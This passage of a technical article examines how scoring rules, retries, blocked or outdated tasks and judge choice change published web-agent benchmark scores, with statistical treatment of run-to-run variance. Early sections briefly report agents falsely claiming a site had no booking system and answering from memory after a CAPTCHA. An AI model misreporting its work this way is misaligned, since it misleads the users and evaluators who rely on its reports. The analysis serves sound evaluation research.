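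The competition used 100 different, hidden tasks, and Han's final entry scored 57. The organisers returned only the total score, so Han couldn't tell how many of the 43 failures involved outdated answers or unreachable sites. He suggests that benchmark designers store a dated screenshot with each reference answer, so that people can at least check whether the page has since changed.

### Blaming the site for the agent's mistake

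Testers can also make the opposite error and excuse failures that the agent could have avoided. Rosset and colleagues give the example of an agent that reports "no booking system available" when its own screenshot shows a booking calendar. Anyone who relied on the agent's report would blame the business's website. Their guidelines also treat giving up after a single failed attempt as the agent's fault. A slow page may cause one click to fail, but the agent can still try again.

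Sometimes the agent creates the obstacle. If it searches for the wrong dates, the hotel site may correctly show that no rooms are available. The last screenshot then looks the same as it would if the hotel had sold out on the right dates.

Faults in the harness are especially easy to mistake for faults in a site. In an early version of Han's agent, every click landed at three-quarters of the intended distance from the left and top edges of the screen. The AI provider's interface had shrunk the screenshots before passing them to the model, and the harness didn't convert the model's coordinates back. None of 1,312 clicks reached the right-hand or bottom quarter of the screen. In the trajectory, it would look as if the buttons weren't responding. A version that corrected the coordinates and included some other changes solved 20 of 24 tasks on the same websites, up from 8.

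In another task, the agent clicked the same dropdown menu nine times and gave up. The browser draws this kind of menu outside the page, so the open menu never appeared in the screenshots. The site was working, but a reviewer who saw only the screenshots could easily conclude that the menu was broken.

Some failures have two causes. When a CAPTCHA blocked an early version of Han's agent, the agent answered from memory, without evidence. Recording only the block or only the unsupported answer would hide the other cause. If the remembered answer had been correct, a verifier that checked only the answer would have recorded a success.

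How often reviewers should suspect the environment depends heavily on the test. Of the 95 failures that Wang and colleagues analysed, 42% began with a wrong decision despite adequate information, 26% with something the agent made up, and 11% with information it misread or dropped. Only one failure began in the environment. These results are weak evidence about live shopping or booking, because the runs were question-answering and programming tasks in sandboxes, and an AI model classified the failures without a human check. They still show that agents cause a large share of the failures in some tests, and that a reviewer who excused every unclear case would be wrong most of the time.

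Excusing failures blamed on the environment can change a score considerably. *Fara-7B* (2025), which presents a computer-use agent, restarts a run up to five times if an environment error, such as a dropped connection or a page timeout, stops it from finishing. In *Weblica* (2026), Kar, Bachmann and colleagues object that such procedures selectively discard failures attributed to the environment. They prefer to fix the number of attempts in advance and count them all.

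The restart rule in *Fara-7B* is fairly narrow, since it applies only to errors that stop the run. Broader rules leave more room for mistakes. If an agent succeeds in 60% of its runs and the tester wrongly blames the website for a quarter of its failures, removing those 10 runs in every 100 raises the success rate to 60/90, or 67%. Repeating the runs has nearly the same effect, because each repeat gives the agent another chance. If the tester relies on the agents' own explanations, the agent that most often reports a broken website will gain the most.

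## How have rules for blocked and outdated tasks moved published scores?

When a site shows a CAPTCHA, or a task asks for a hotel room on a date that has passed, the tester can count the run as a failure, repeat it, edit the task, or remove it from the benchmark. Teams that tested agents on WebVoyager made different choices, and these could change an agent's score by more than the gaps between the leading agents' scores.

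### Eleven scores on one benchmark

Akkil and colleagues work mainly at Emergence AI, a company that develops web agents. In March 2026 they published an audit of WebVoyager, in which two people checked each of the 643 tasks. They also compared 11 published evaluations that used the benchmark, but could establish how the testers scored CAPTCHAs and rate limits in only three, one of an agent called Wilbur and two of Emergence AI's own Agent-E. In all three, the testers counted CAPTCHAs and rate limits as failures.

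Counting CAPTCHAs as failures lowers a score by an unknown amount. Agent-E's better score was 81.2%. If CAPTCHAs had stopped 5% of its runs, Agent-E would have succeeded in 85.5% of the others, almost the same as the 85.8% that Skyvern's developers reported for their rival agent. Without knowing how Skyvern's developers counted CAPTCHAs, a reader can't tell which agent was better.

Removing tasks raises a score if the agent would have failed them. For four agents the number of removed tasks is known, so it is possible to calculate how low each score would be if every removed task counted as a failure:

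| Agent | Reported score | Tasks removed | Score if all removed tasks were failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 89% | 55 | 81.4% |
| OpenAI's Operator | 87% | 35 | 82.3% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 85.8% | 8 | 84.7% |
| Convergence | 82% | 3 | 81.6% |

The figure of 35 comes from OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025). Browser Use drops from first place to last in the right-hand column. That column is the worst case, because some of the removed tasks were impossible for any agent. But Akkil and colleagues found that many of the 55 tasks that Browser Use's developers called "impossible" were merely difficult, so some of the 7.6 points probably came from leaving out hard tasks.

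Later teams have also disagreed about which tasks are impossible. *Fara-7B* removed about 48 tasks for tests in late 2025. In notes on its Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model from around the same time, Google reports keeping 559 tasks, which means it removed 84. Drift is unlikely to explain so large a difference over so short a time.

Editing a task can also make it easier. One WebVoyager task asks for a chocolate chip cookie recipe with a five-star rating. Skyvern's developers changed this to at least 4.5 stars, so the agent doesn't have to search several pages of results for a perfect score. Teams also replaced expired dates in different ways, and many didn't explain how. Agent-E's testers added eight months to each date, while the Fara-7B team moved a Bali hotel stay from January 2024 to January 2026.

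The way Browser Use's developers checked verdicts also biased its score upward. An AI verifier labelled each run "success", "failure" or "unknown", and people then reviewed and corrected only the runs labelled "failure" or "unknown". Suppose an agent really completes 80 of 100 tasks, and the verifier wrongly fails 8 of those and wrongly passes 4 of the other 20. Its raw score is 76%. Reviewing only the failures restores the 8 successful runs but leaves the 4 wrong passes, so the final score is 84% rather than 80%.

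### OpenAI's Operator: 87% or 68.6%?

OpenAI released Operator, an agent that works in a browser on OpenAI's own servers, in January 2025. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* gave Operator's success rate on WebVoyager as 87.0%. Akkil and colleagues measured 68.6% on Emergence WebVoyager, their revised version of the benchmark. Operator's success rate there ranged from 100% on Apple's website to 35% on Booking.com.

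The 18.4-point difference can't be attributed entirely to environmental noise, because the tasks changed too. About 15% of the original tasks were questions about well-known facts, such as the men's 100-metre world record, which a model can recall or find with one search. The revised benchmark drops these, and about 10% of its 535 tasks need deeper reasoning or longer navigation.

The new tasks also name the website the agent must use. In the original, an agent that couldn't find a vegetarian lasagne on Allrecipes could look on another site and still pass. On Emergence WebVoyager, that counts as a failure. An agent could also switch sites when one blocked it, so the restriction makes disturbances more likely to cause a failure.

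The judges also differed. OpenAI used GPT-4o, following WebVoyager's automatic procedure, while Akkil and colleagues had two researchers review each run. Human judges can be much stricter. The Fara-7B agent scored 73.5% on WebVoyager with the GPT-4o judge, but 62% when Browserbase, a browser-hosting company, reran it with human judges.

A rough calculation with deliberately extreme assumptions shows that these changes could explain Operator's whole drop, from 87% to the 68.6% that Akkil and colleagues measured, without any change in environmental noise. If Operator had solved all of the easy 15% of tasks, removing them would lower its score to 72/85, or about 85%. If it then failed all of the harder 10%, its score would be about 76%. If stricter judging lowered that by another 11.5 points, as it did for Fara-7B, the score would be about 65%, which is below the measured figure.

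Akkil and colleagues' rules for disturbances were also fairly lenient. A person could step in when a necessary site showed a CAPTCHA, and the testers could repeat runs that had clearly failed for external reasons. OpenAI doesn't mention a rule for either case in its account.

Two other teams have tested OpenAI's agent on WebVoyager, using the version available to developers:

| Tester | Tasks | Judge | Success rate |
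|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2025 | 608 | GPT-4o | 87.0% |
| Akkil and colleagues | 535, revised | Two people per run | 68.6% |
| Fara-7B team, October–November 2025 | about 595 | GPT-4o | 70.9% |
| Browserbase, October 2025 | Same set for every agent | People | 61.0% |

VentureBeat's *Google's AI can now surf the web for you* reports the Browserbase result. The Fara-7B team's result is the most informative because the team used the original type of judge and most of the original tasks, yet its score is still 16 points below OpenAI's. Judging and harder tasks therefore can't be the main reason for that gap. The team allowed 100 steps per task, while OpenAI allowed 200. It also used a different browser. OpenAI had chosen Operator's own browser because the model relies on seeing the address bar and the back button. The websites had changed between the two tests and may have blocked the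 two browsers at different rates. Nobody has published a breakdown that separates these effects.

OpenAI warned in 2025 that its 87.0% result might not be comparable with earlier ones, because each team had removed different tasks. In 2026, *Fara-1.5* still lists that score next to 89.3% for the largest Fara-1.5 model and concludes that the new model outperforms Operator. The 2.3-point lead is much smaller than the differences between tests of OpenAI's agent.

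Operator's scores are now mainly of historical interest. An agent built on GPT-5.4, which the Fara-1.5 team used to generate training data, completed 93.4% of its WebVoyager tasks. With so few failures left, the rules for blocked and outdated tasks can affect a larger share of them. If blocking stopped 3% of runs, it would account for almost half of the agent's failures.

### How Online-Mind2Web keeps its tasks working

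Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web partly because they doubted WebVoyager scores near 90%. To test how easy WebVoyager was, they wrote an agent that makes one Google search, opens a result and looks for the answer there. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web.

*An Illusion of Progress? Assessing the Current State of Web Agents* left out tasks that were ambiguous or no longer worked, and websites with strong protection against bots. Each agent started on a specified website and was told not to use Google Search. At least two people judged every run, and a third settled disagreements. Operator succeeded in 61.3% of tasks.

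Xue and colleagues also built an automatic verifier, WebJudge, which lists the task's requirements, selects the relevant screenshots, and decides whether the agent met every requirement. On the same set of Operator runs, WebJudge gave a success rate of 71.8% with GPT-4o and 58.3% with o4-mini, another OpenAI model. The websites and the agent's actions were identical, so the 13.5-point difference came only from the choice of judge model.

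The OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State University team that runs the leaderboard, now tells entrants to use o4-mini. Entrants must also start from the specified site and leave the agent's own statements out of the record that WebJudge receives, because those statements may describe things that never happened. A separate leaderboard shows scores from human judges. According to Kohli (2026), the data company Careerflow became the official provider of those judgments in July 2026 (*Careerflow is now the official human evaluation partner for Online Mind2Web*). Careerflow has more than one person review each run independently and sells this service to entrants.

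The tasks in *Online-Mind2Web* need regular repair. Its update log lists 36 replacements on 3 November 2025, for tasks that had stopped working or whose sites had begun to use CAPTCHAs. The maintainers replaced ten more by 2 January 2026, bringing the total to 15% of the benchmark in two months. Three of the 36 had already needed an update in April 2025.

The maintainers try to keep each new task on the same website and at a similar length, and they add a date to its identifier. The date lets anyone comparing two scores check whether the agents did the same tasks. This matters because, if all 36 tasks had been impossible in October 2025, no agent could have scored above 88% then, while an equally good agent tested a month later could have scored up to 12 points more.

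Some benchmarks deal with unavailable items in the scoring instead. Under WebJudge's instructions, an agent that searched correctly passes even if the site found no match. WebTailBench, a benchmark from the Fara-7B team, gives full credit to an agent that correctly reports that a booking is sold out. Some of its tasks include an instruction to say so if no flight is available. These rules can keep a task usable when the site changes, but the verifier has to check that the agent didn't get an empty page by searching for the wrong dates.

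Scores on Online-Mind2Web still depend on who runs the test. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* gives two results for each of two agents:

| Agent | Official leaderboard | Browserbase's test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 65.7% |
| OpenAI's agent | 61.3% | 44.3% |

Gemini leads by 7.7 points in one column and 21.4 in the other. One likely reason is the step limit. Browserbase's *Training & evaluating browser agents* reports a limit of 50 steps, while Xue and colleagues found that Operator often produced more than 100 screenshots in a run. Also, the leaderboard entry was for the Operator product, while Browserbase tested the model available to developers.

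Newer agents do better on Online-Mind2Web. With o4-mini as the judge, the largest Fara-1.5 model scored 72.3% and the agent built on GPT-5.4 scored 83.4%. But Steel.dev warns in its list of published results, *Online-Mind2Web*, that scores can depend heavily on whether the judge was a person, WebJudge or a custom AI system. Princeton University's HAL project ran its own tests and reports a top score of 42.33%, for GPT-5, on its *Online Mind2Web* page. The page also lists a score of 32% for the same model at the same setting. Each score comes from a single run, and the project has stopped adding models while it works on measuring reliability.

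### Which failures earn a second attempt?

On Emergence WebVoyager, a tester may repeat a run only if something external clearly caused the failure, such as a CAPTCHA, a rate limit or a temporary outage. Mistakes in reasoning or navigation and crashes caused by bugs in the agent's own software count as failures. The tester has to judge in each case whether the cause is clear enough.

The Fara-7B team's rule leaves less to judgment because it allows a restart only after an error that the testing program can detect. A task can be restarted up to five times, each time in a fresh browser. A run that ends with a wrong answer or uses all 100 steps counts as finished and is not restarted. A task that still can't finish after the restarts counts as wrong. The team applied the rule to every agent it tested and averaged the scores from three complete evaluations.

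A CAPTCHA page usually loads without any error, so if an agent reaches one and gives up, the Fara-7B rule treats the run as finished and it still counts as a failure. The Fara-1.5 team therefore added a second pass. They first run every task through Browserbase, whose hosted browsers reduce blocking, and then repeat the tasks that failed because a site blocked the agent, without Browserbase. Switching connections can help where a simple repeat would not, because a site that blocks one network may accept another.

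While developing a multi-agent system to generate training data, the Fara-7B team found that restarting after environment errors raised the system's WebVoyager success rate from 49% to 53%. Adding Browserbase raised it to 55%. Many of the gaps between agents on the leaderboards are about as large as the 4-point gain from restarting.

The connection mattered far more for some kinds of task. When the same team generated training data from single-item shopping tasks, 9% of attempts succeeded without Browserbase and 35% with it. For flights, the rate rose from 3% to 11%. The team's own AI verifiers judged these runs, but the nearly fourfold difference still suggests that a tester's choice of browser service can matter more than the choice of agent on shopping sites.

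### What a loose retry rule does to a score

In the earlier example, an agent succeeds in 60% of its runs, and a tester wrongly blames the website for 10 of the 40 failures in every 100 runs. If the tester repeats those 10 runs once instead of removing them, the agent succeeds in 6 of the repeats and its score rises to 66%.

For an agent with true success rate *p*, when the tester wrongly repeats a share *m* of its failures, the score after one repeat is:

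S = p + m(1 − p)p

The second term is the bias, which is largest for an agent that succeeds half the time. When *m* = 0.25, it adds 6.25 points to that agent's score but only 2.25 points to the score of an agent with a true rate of 90%, which has few failures to repeat. Allowing more repeats under the same rule hardly changes the result. If the tester excuses a quarter of the new failures each time, the 60% agent's score rises to 66.6% after a second round and never passes 66.7%.

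The formula holds only if a repeat is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. Failed tasks are usually harder than average, so the real bias is often smaller. If only 20% of the repeats succeeded, the score would be 62%.

Most live tests have both real disturbances and mistaken excuses. Take the same agent, but let CAPTCHAs stop 10 of every 100 runs. The agent then succeeds in 54 runs and fails 36 by its own mistakes. Each repeat has the same 54% chance of success, since a CAPTCHA may appear again:

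| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Count CAPTCHA runs as failures | 54.0% |
| Repeat CAPTCHA runs once | 59.4% |
| Remove CAPTCHA runs | 60.0% |
| Repeat CAPTCHA runs and a quarter of the other failures once | 64.3% |

The same agent on the same websites can score from 54% to 64%, depending on the rule for blocked and outdated tasks. If a developer scores its own agent under the rule that gives 64% and compares it with an equally good rival scored under the rule that gives 54%, its agent will appear to lead by 10 points.

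Discarding runs that the environment interrupted can raise an agent's score, even if testers always identify the cause correctly. Longer runs have more chances to lose a connection, and Xue and colleagues found that failed runs by Operator and two other agents took nearly twice as many steps as successful ones. Suppose successful runs take 15 steps and failed ones 30, and each step has a 1% chance of an error that ends the run. About 86% of the runs that would have succeeded will finish, compared with 74% of those that would have failed. If the tester restarts every interrupted run until one finishes, an agent with a true success rate of 60% will score about 64%.

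This bias supports Kar and colleagues' objection to restarts. Their fixed number of attempts avoids the bias, but every dropped connection then lowers the score. A tester can limit both problems by publishing the score before and after retries, along with the number of runs repeated for each agent.

### Choosing the tasks and the date in advance

Testers can also avoid some of these decisions by designing tasks carefully and running them promptly. *CAP* began with 139 popular websites and excluded those that blocked automated visitors or required a login, which left 108. Its tasks used relative dates, price ranges and several acceptable answers, so that a small change on a site wouldn't make a task impossible. It also evaluated agents on each task within about a week of preparing it, and recommends publishing the test date with any score.

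Websites have little time to change in a week, but an A/B test or an intermittent CAPTCHA can still affect one run and not the next. Browserbase controlled timing more tightly when it compared Gemini with its rivals. According to Google, every model did the same tasks on the same websites on the same day. Browserbase also gave them the same time limits and measures against blocking.

Excluding sites in advance is more transparent than removing tasks after seeing the results, since the tester can't selectively remove the tasks its own agent failed. But the score then covers only the remaining sites. CAP's team dropped 31 of its 139 candidate sites (22%), and an agent sent to one of those may not be able to get in at all.

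## How much can repeated runs and paired comparisons separate?

If an agent finds the right hotel in seven out of ten runs, the three failures may come from the agent's random sampling, the site, or both. Repeated runs can help a tester estimate how much of the variation comes from each, but only if the site's state differs between runs.

### Splitting the variance

Let Y be 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let e be the state of the environment that the run meets, such as the version of the calendar. Variance measures how widely results scatter around their average. For a yes-or-no result with success rate *p*, it equals p(1 − p). The law of total variance splits it into two parts:

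Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|e)] + Var(E[Y|e])

E means "the average of", and the vertical bar means "given". The first part is the average variance among runs that meet the same state, including variance caused by the agent's random sampling. The second part is the variance of the success rate across states.

The formula follows because a variance equals the average of the squares minus the square of the average. Within one state, then, E[Y²|e] = Var(Y|e) + (E[Y|e])². Averaging over all states gives E[Y²] = E[Var(Y|e)] + E[(E[Y|e])²]. Subtracting (E[Y])² from both sides turns the left side into Var(Y). On the right, E[(E[Y|e])²] − (E[Y])² is the variance of the success rates, because their average across states is E[Y].

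Take a site that gives 80% of runs one calendar and 20% another:

| | Variant 1 | Variant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Success rate | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Variance within the variant | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Squared distance from the overall average | 0.01 | 0.16 |

The overall success rate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The variance within variants is 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.21 = 0.17, and the variance between them is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.04. The A/B test therefore accounts for only 19% of the total variance, although the second calendar lowers the agent's success rate by 50 percentage points.

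Suppose the tester uses one account, which the site has assigned to variant 2. Ten runs will average about three successes. A standard 95% confidence interval for three successes in ten goes from about 7% to 65%, which excludes the true overall rate of 70%. The tester can't detect the problem from the scatter either, because runs within variant 2 have a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, the same as runs across all visitors. The tester would reasonably conclude that the agent is bad at booking hotels.

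If the tester spreads N runs evenly over *a* accounts, and the site assigns each account a variant independently and permanently, the variance of the average is:

0.04/a + 0.17/N

| Accounts | Runs per account | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 24 points |
| 1 | 100 | 20 points |
| 10 | 1 | 14 points |
| 10 | 10 | 8 points |
| 100 | 1 | 5 points |

Ten runs from ten accounts give a better estimate than a hundred runs from one account. The usual standard error formula understates the uncertainty of those hundred runs because it treats every run as independent. It gives 4 or 5 points when the real figure is 20.

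### pass^k and the intraclass correlation

The metric pass^k estimates the probability that k runs of the same task all succeed. It can distinguish an agent that fails the same tasks every time from one that has the same average success rate but fails different tasks each time. If the agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. A benchmark's pass^k is the average over its tasks. With seven successes in ten runs, pass^3 is 35/120, or 0.29. The similarly named pass@k estimates the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. For the same ten runs, pass@3 is 119/120.

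An agent that solves each task 70% of the time has a pass^3 of 0.7³, or 0.34. An agent that always solves 70% of the tasks and never solves the others has the same average success rate, but its pass^3 is 0.70.

On a live site, pass^k also depends on whether the runs share an account. In the calendar example, three runs in fresh browsers all succeed with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. If the three runs share an account, they also share a variant, and the probability rises to 0.8 × 0.8³ + 0.2 × 0.3³ = 0.415. The agent appears more reliable although nothing about it has changed. The right figure depends on whether the customer always uses the same account or arrives as a new visitor every time.

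The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures how much of the variance comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b² is the variance of success rates across tasks, and σ_w² is the average variance among runs of the same task. An ICC near 1 means the agent nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails the others, while an ICC near 0 means that knowing which task was run hardly helps to predict the result.

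Mustahsan and colleagues calculated the ICC for agents that answer questions using web search, with 64 runs per question. On the hardest level of the GAIA benchmark, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 6.6% and an ICC of 0.304. GPT-5 was both more accurate and more consistent, with an accuracy of 44.2% and an ICC of 0.629. On another benchmark, FRAMES, GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-4o but less consistent, with an ICC of 0.496 compared with 0.735 for GPT-4o.

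Estimating the ICC takes many runs. With only two per question, GPT-4o's ICC on the hard GAIA questions was 0.428 instead of 0.304, because luck made the questions look more different than they were. Mustahsan and colleagues found that estimates settled after 8 to 16 runs on the easier levels and about 32 on the hardest.

They recommend spending a limited budget on more tasks before more runs of each. In their example, 100 tasks with 4 runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. This advice works less well on live sites when the tasks share an account. The same unusual calendar could affect all of WebVoyager's Booking.com tasks, and adding more of them wouldn't average out its effect.

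An A/B test can also raise the ICC by making equally hard tasks appear to differ in difficulty. If there are many such tasks, each on its own site, and every site runs the calendar test independently, then with fresh browsers every task has a success rate of 70% and the ICC is 0. With one permanent account per site, each task stays on one variant, so some tasks have a success rate of 80% and others 30%. The variance between tasks becomes 0.04, and the ICC rises to 0.04/0.21, or 0.19.

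Even a low ICC doesn't show that the instability comes from the agent. On one expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on professional software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third. Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. *SaaS-Bench* attributes such swings to early steps in a long task constraining later ones. On a live site, a slow page at step 3 could start the same kind of divergence.

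### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

When two agents attempt the same tasks, most of the evidence about which is better comes from the tasks where their results differ. McNemar's test uses only those. Let *b* be the number of tasks that only agent A solves, and *c* the number that only agent B solves. The test statistic is:

χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c)

If the agents are equally good, b and c should be close, and the statistic will exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

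Suppose A solves 180 of 300 tasks and B solves 165. If the tester ignores the pairing, the 5-point lead is only 1.2 standard errors, a difference that chance could easily produce. But if A alone solved 30 tasks and B alone solved 15, McNemar's statistic is 15²/45 = 5.0, which is significant at the 5% level. Pairing helps because it removes the tasks that were easy or hard for both agents.

Two agents' results will differ on many tasks even if neither agent is better. *WatchPoint* (2026) tests coding agents on web-development projects, and two of its test configurations used the same model and set-up at temperature 0 for their first attempts. On 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%), one attempt passed and the other failed. With 113 disagreements, chance alone could easily give one configuration 21 more passes than the other, or about 2 percentage points of the total score. A second pair of identical configurations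 disagreed on 12.7% of tasks, and one project's score fell from 60% to 25%.

McNemar's test allows for this kind of disagreement, provided that each task is separate evidence. A disturbance that affects many tasks at once breaks this assumption. Suppose two equally good agents each solve 15 tasks that the other fails. Then one site blocks agent B for an afternoon, and B fails 20 tasks that both would have solved. The block alone raises b from 15 to 35 while c stays at 15, so the statistic is 20²/50 = 8.0. If the tasks were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance only about 0.5% of the time.

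Disturbances may also affect the agents unequally without any large event. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a study of web agents, points out that a method which calls its model more often has more chances to hit a timeout or server error. Pairing the tasks doesn't correct for this. A tester might want to count the extra failures against that method, since its users would face more timeouts too, but they aren't evidence that it makes worse decisions.

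Pairing also requires both agents to do the same tasks. *PersonaTrail* replays recorded routes before each round of testing and drops any task that neither the replay nor an AI check shows to be possible. Two agents tested in different rounds may therefore have different task lists, and McNemar's test can use only the tasks that appear on both lists.

### How many runs does a small gain need?

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) studied variation between identical runs on programming tasks, where an agent works on a fixed copy of the code and meets no advertisements or A/B tests. The study tested three models in two harnesses at two temperatures, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests. This produced 60,000 trajectories.

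For a single combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which other requests they process at the same time, and this can change which word the model ranks first. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview also did much worse at temperature 0, solving 20.4% of tasks compared with 31.4% at temperature 1.

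Small differences grow because everything the model writes becomes part of its input. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model's first 93 tokens (words or parts of words) were identical. Then one run continued with "Let me search for" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

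Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs a tester needs to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the 5% significance level. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, the median in their data, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. The formula is n = 2 × 2.8² × σ²/Δ², where n is the number of runs per agent, σ is the standard deviation and Δ is the gain, so halving the gain quadruples the number of runs.

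A live site adds its own variation through conditions that change from one round to the next, such as outages or a change of variant. If these add another 1.5 points of standard deviation, the variance doubles and detecting a 2-point gain takes 18 rounds. For two agents on WebVoyager's 643 tasks, that is more than 23,000 runs. So many visits could also get the agents blocked more often.

Published comparisons rarely come close to this. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) collected 171 results from nine papers on methods that improve an agent by rewriting its prompts, stored skills or memories. The median lead over the strongest competitor was 3.4 points, and none of the results came with an estimate of variance. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, detecting a lead of that size would take about 23 independent runs of each method. With one run of each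 of four methods, a tester would identify the best 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess.

Zeng and colleagues split the variance as above, with the rewritten agent in place of the environment state. Each run of a method produces a different agent, so testing one agent 16 times doesn't show how much the next one will differ. Likewise, repeated runs from a single account don't show how much results differ between variants.

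Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied one task in much more depth. They asked six pairings of a coding agent and a model to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each pairing 52 times. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. In comparisons of three runs each, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Ranking the pairings reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

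They kept the agents' versions, the data and the type of machine constant, but not the model providers' servers, so changes in those servers' software, load or routing may have caused some of this variation.

### How much unreliability is left when the screen hardly changes?

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) reports ten runs of an agent built on GPT-5 on OSWorld, a benchmark of 361 desktop computer tasks. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time, so it was inconsistent on about 42%.

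To test how much of this comes from the environment, they altered the desktop in ways that shouldn't affect the tasks. They changed the wallpaper, the size of the cursor, the position of the dock (the bar of app icons), the icon style and the time zone. They compared three runs on the normal desktop with a set of three in which two of the desktops were altered:

| Agent's model | pass^3, same desktop | pass^3, altered desktops | pass^3, clarified instructions |
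|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.454 | 0.416 | 0.576 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.612 | 0.557 | 0.673 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 0.357 | 0.355 | 0.382 |

Only Claude's drop was statistically significant. The number of tasks it solved in all three runs fell by 20.

Cosmetic changes to the desktop can explain only a small part of the unreliability in this test, because most of it was also present on the normal desktop. Claude's average success rate there was 70.2%, 9.0 points above its pass^3. With the altered desktops, that gap grew to 11.8 points, and GPT-5's grew from 12.2 to 14.5. Live apps can change much more than their wallpaper, so this result doesn't set an upper limit on how much unreliability their changes could cause. But it does mean that a tester shouldn't assume the website caused a failure just because another run succeeded.

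The last column of the table shows the effect of rewriting the instructions to state what the verifier checks. Rewriting them raised GPT-5's pass^3 by 12.2 points, more than three times as much as the altered desktops had lowered it. For Claude, the two effects were about the same size.

Some of the original instructions were ambiguous. One asked the agent to make Times New Roman "the default font". An agent changed the default for the open document, but the verifier checked the setting for all future documents. Other instructions contradicted the verifier. One task asked for the addresses of five self-service machines, but a faulty check accepted only a document with exactly three entries. Correcting such a task raises the agent's score without making the agent more reliable, so part of the gain from clarification comes from fixing errors in the benchmark.

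In another of their experiments, the environment played a larger role. They ran three smaller models at temperature 0 with software that prevents the rounding differences between batches of requests. If the same screen always leads to the same action, an agent should pass or fail all three runs of a task, and its pass^3 should equal its average success rate. Instead, the Qwen agent averaged 29.3% but had a pass^3 of 16.6%. The other two agents had gaps of about 8 points.

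Unless some randomness remained in the agents, the screens must have differed between runs. The study doesn't identify the cause. Timing could be one, since a screenshot taken a moment earlier can show a half-open menu. Changes in web content could be another, because some OSWorld tasks use live sites such as Google Scholar. Even a resettable desktop may have enough environmental noise to change what an agent does.

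### Running the agents at the same time

The simplest improvement for a live test is to alternate between agents instead of running all of agent A's tasks on Monday and all of agent B's on Tuesday. Ideally, both attempt the same task at the same moment. A price change, a long outage or a redesign then affects both, so drift has little effect on the comparison.

Researchers who audit search engines worked out the details of this design more than a decade ago. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) wanted to measure how much Google and Bing adapt results to the user, so they had to exclude every other reason two people might get different results, including A/B tests. All their accounts made each search at the same time, from neighbouring internet addresses, and they sent every request to one fixed server because a company's data centres can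 return different results.

They also waited 11 minutes between searches, because one search could affect the results of the next for about ten minutes. For example, someone who searched Google for "hawaii" and then for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain, got results about its shops in Hawaii. *Domain-specific queries and Web search personalization* (Hoang et al., 2015) later used the same wait and the same simultaneous searches. An agent that makes several searches within one task can't wait 11 minutes between them, but a tester can leave that gap between tasks. With 45 tasks on one site, the gaps add up to about eight hours.

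Simultaneous runs can still differ in anything the site sets separately for each visitor, such as A/B variants and advertisements. The agents can also interfere with each other, for instance if one reserves the last available room. Even if they start together, a slower agent can reach the checkout page minutes after a faster one.

### Rotating the accounts

If agent A always uses account 1 and agent B always uses account 2, any difference between the accounts looks like a difference between the agents. To prevent this, the tester can swap the accounts halfway through. Suppose account 1 has the easy calendar and account 2 the hard one. In the first round, A succeeds in 80% of runs and B in 30%. After the swap, A succeeds in 30% and B in 80%. Both average 55%, so the comparison correctly shows no difference. But 55% underestimates the 70% that the agents would achieve with new visitors' accounts,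 because half the test runs use the hard calendar instead of a fifth.

Using more accounts brings the mix of variants in the test closer to the mix real visitors see, though rare variants are easy to miss. If a variant is shown to 20% of visitors, the chance that none of ten accounts gets it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

Rotation can't undo what an agent has done to an account. If agent A leaves a hotel in the saved list or changes the currency, agent B inherits the change. Varying which agent goes first across accounts spreads this effect between the agents but doesn't remove it. Rotation also fails if the site moves an account to another variant between rounds.

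If A handles the hard calendar better and B handles the easy one better, the winner depends on how many visitors get each calendar. The rotated test is fair for its own mix of accounts, but customers may meet a different mix.

### Control accounts

Hannák and colleagues paired a test account with a control account that had the same profile and made the same searches at the same time. Any difference between the two accounts' results had to be noise, so the researchers counted only differences above that level as personalization. In one test, identical browsers received almost the same set of Google results, with a similarity of 0.998 out of 1. The order varied more, with a rank correlation of 0.88, so an agent that opens the first result could end up on a different page from an identical agent.

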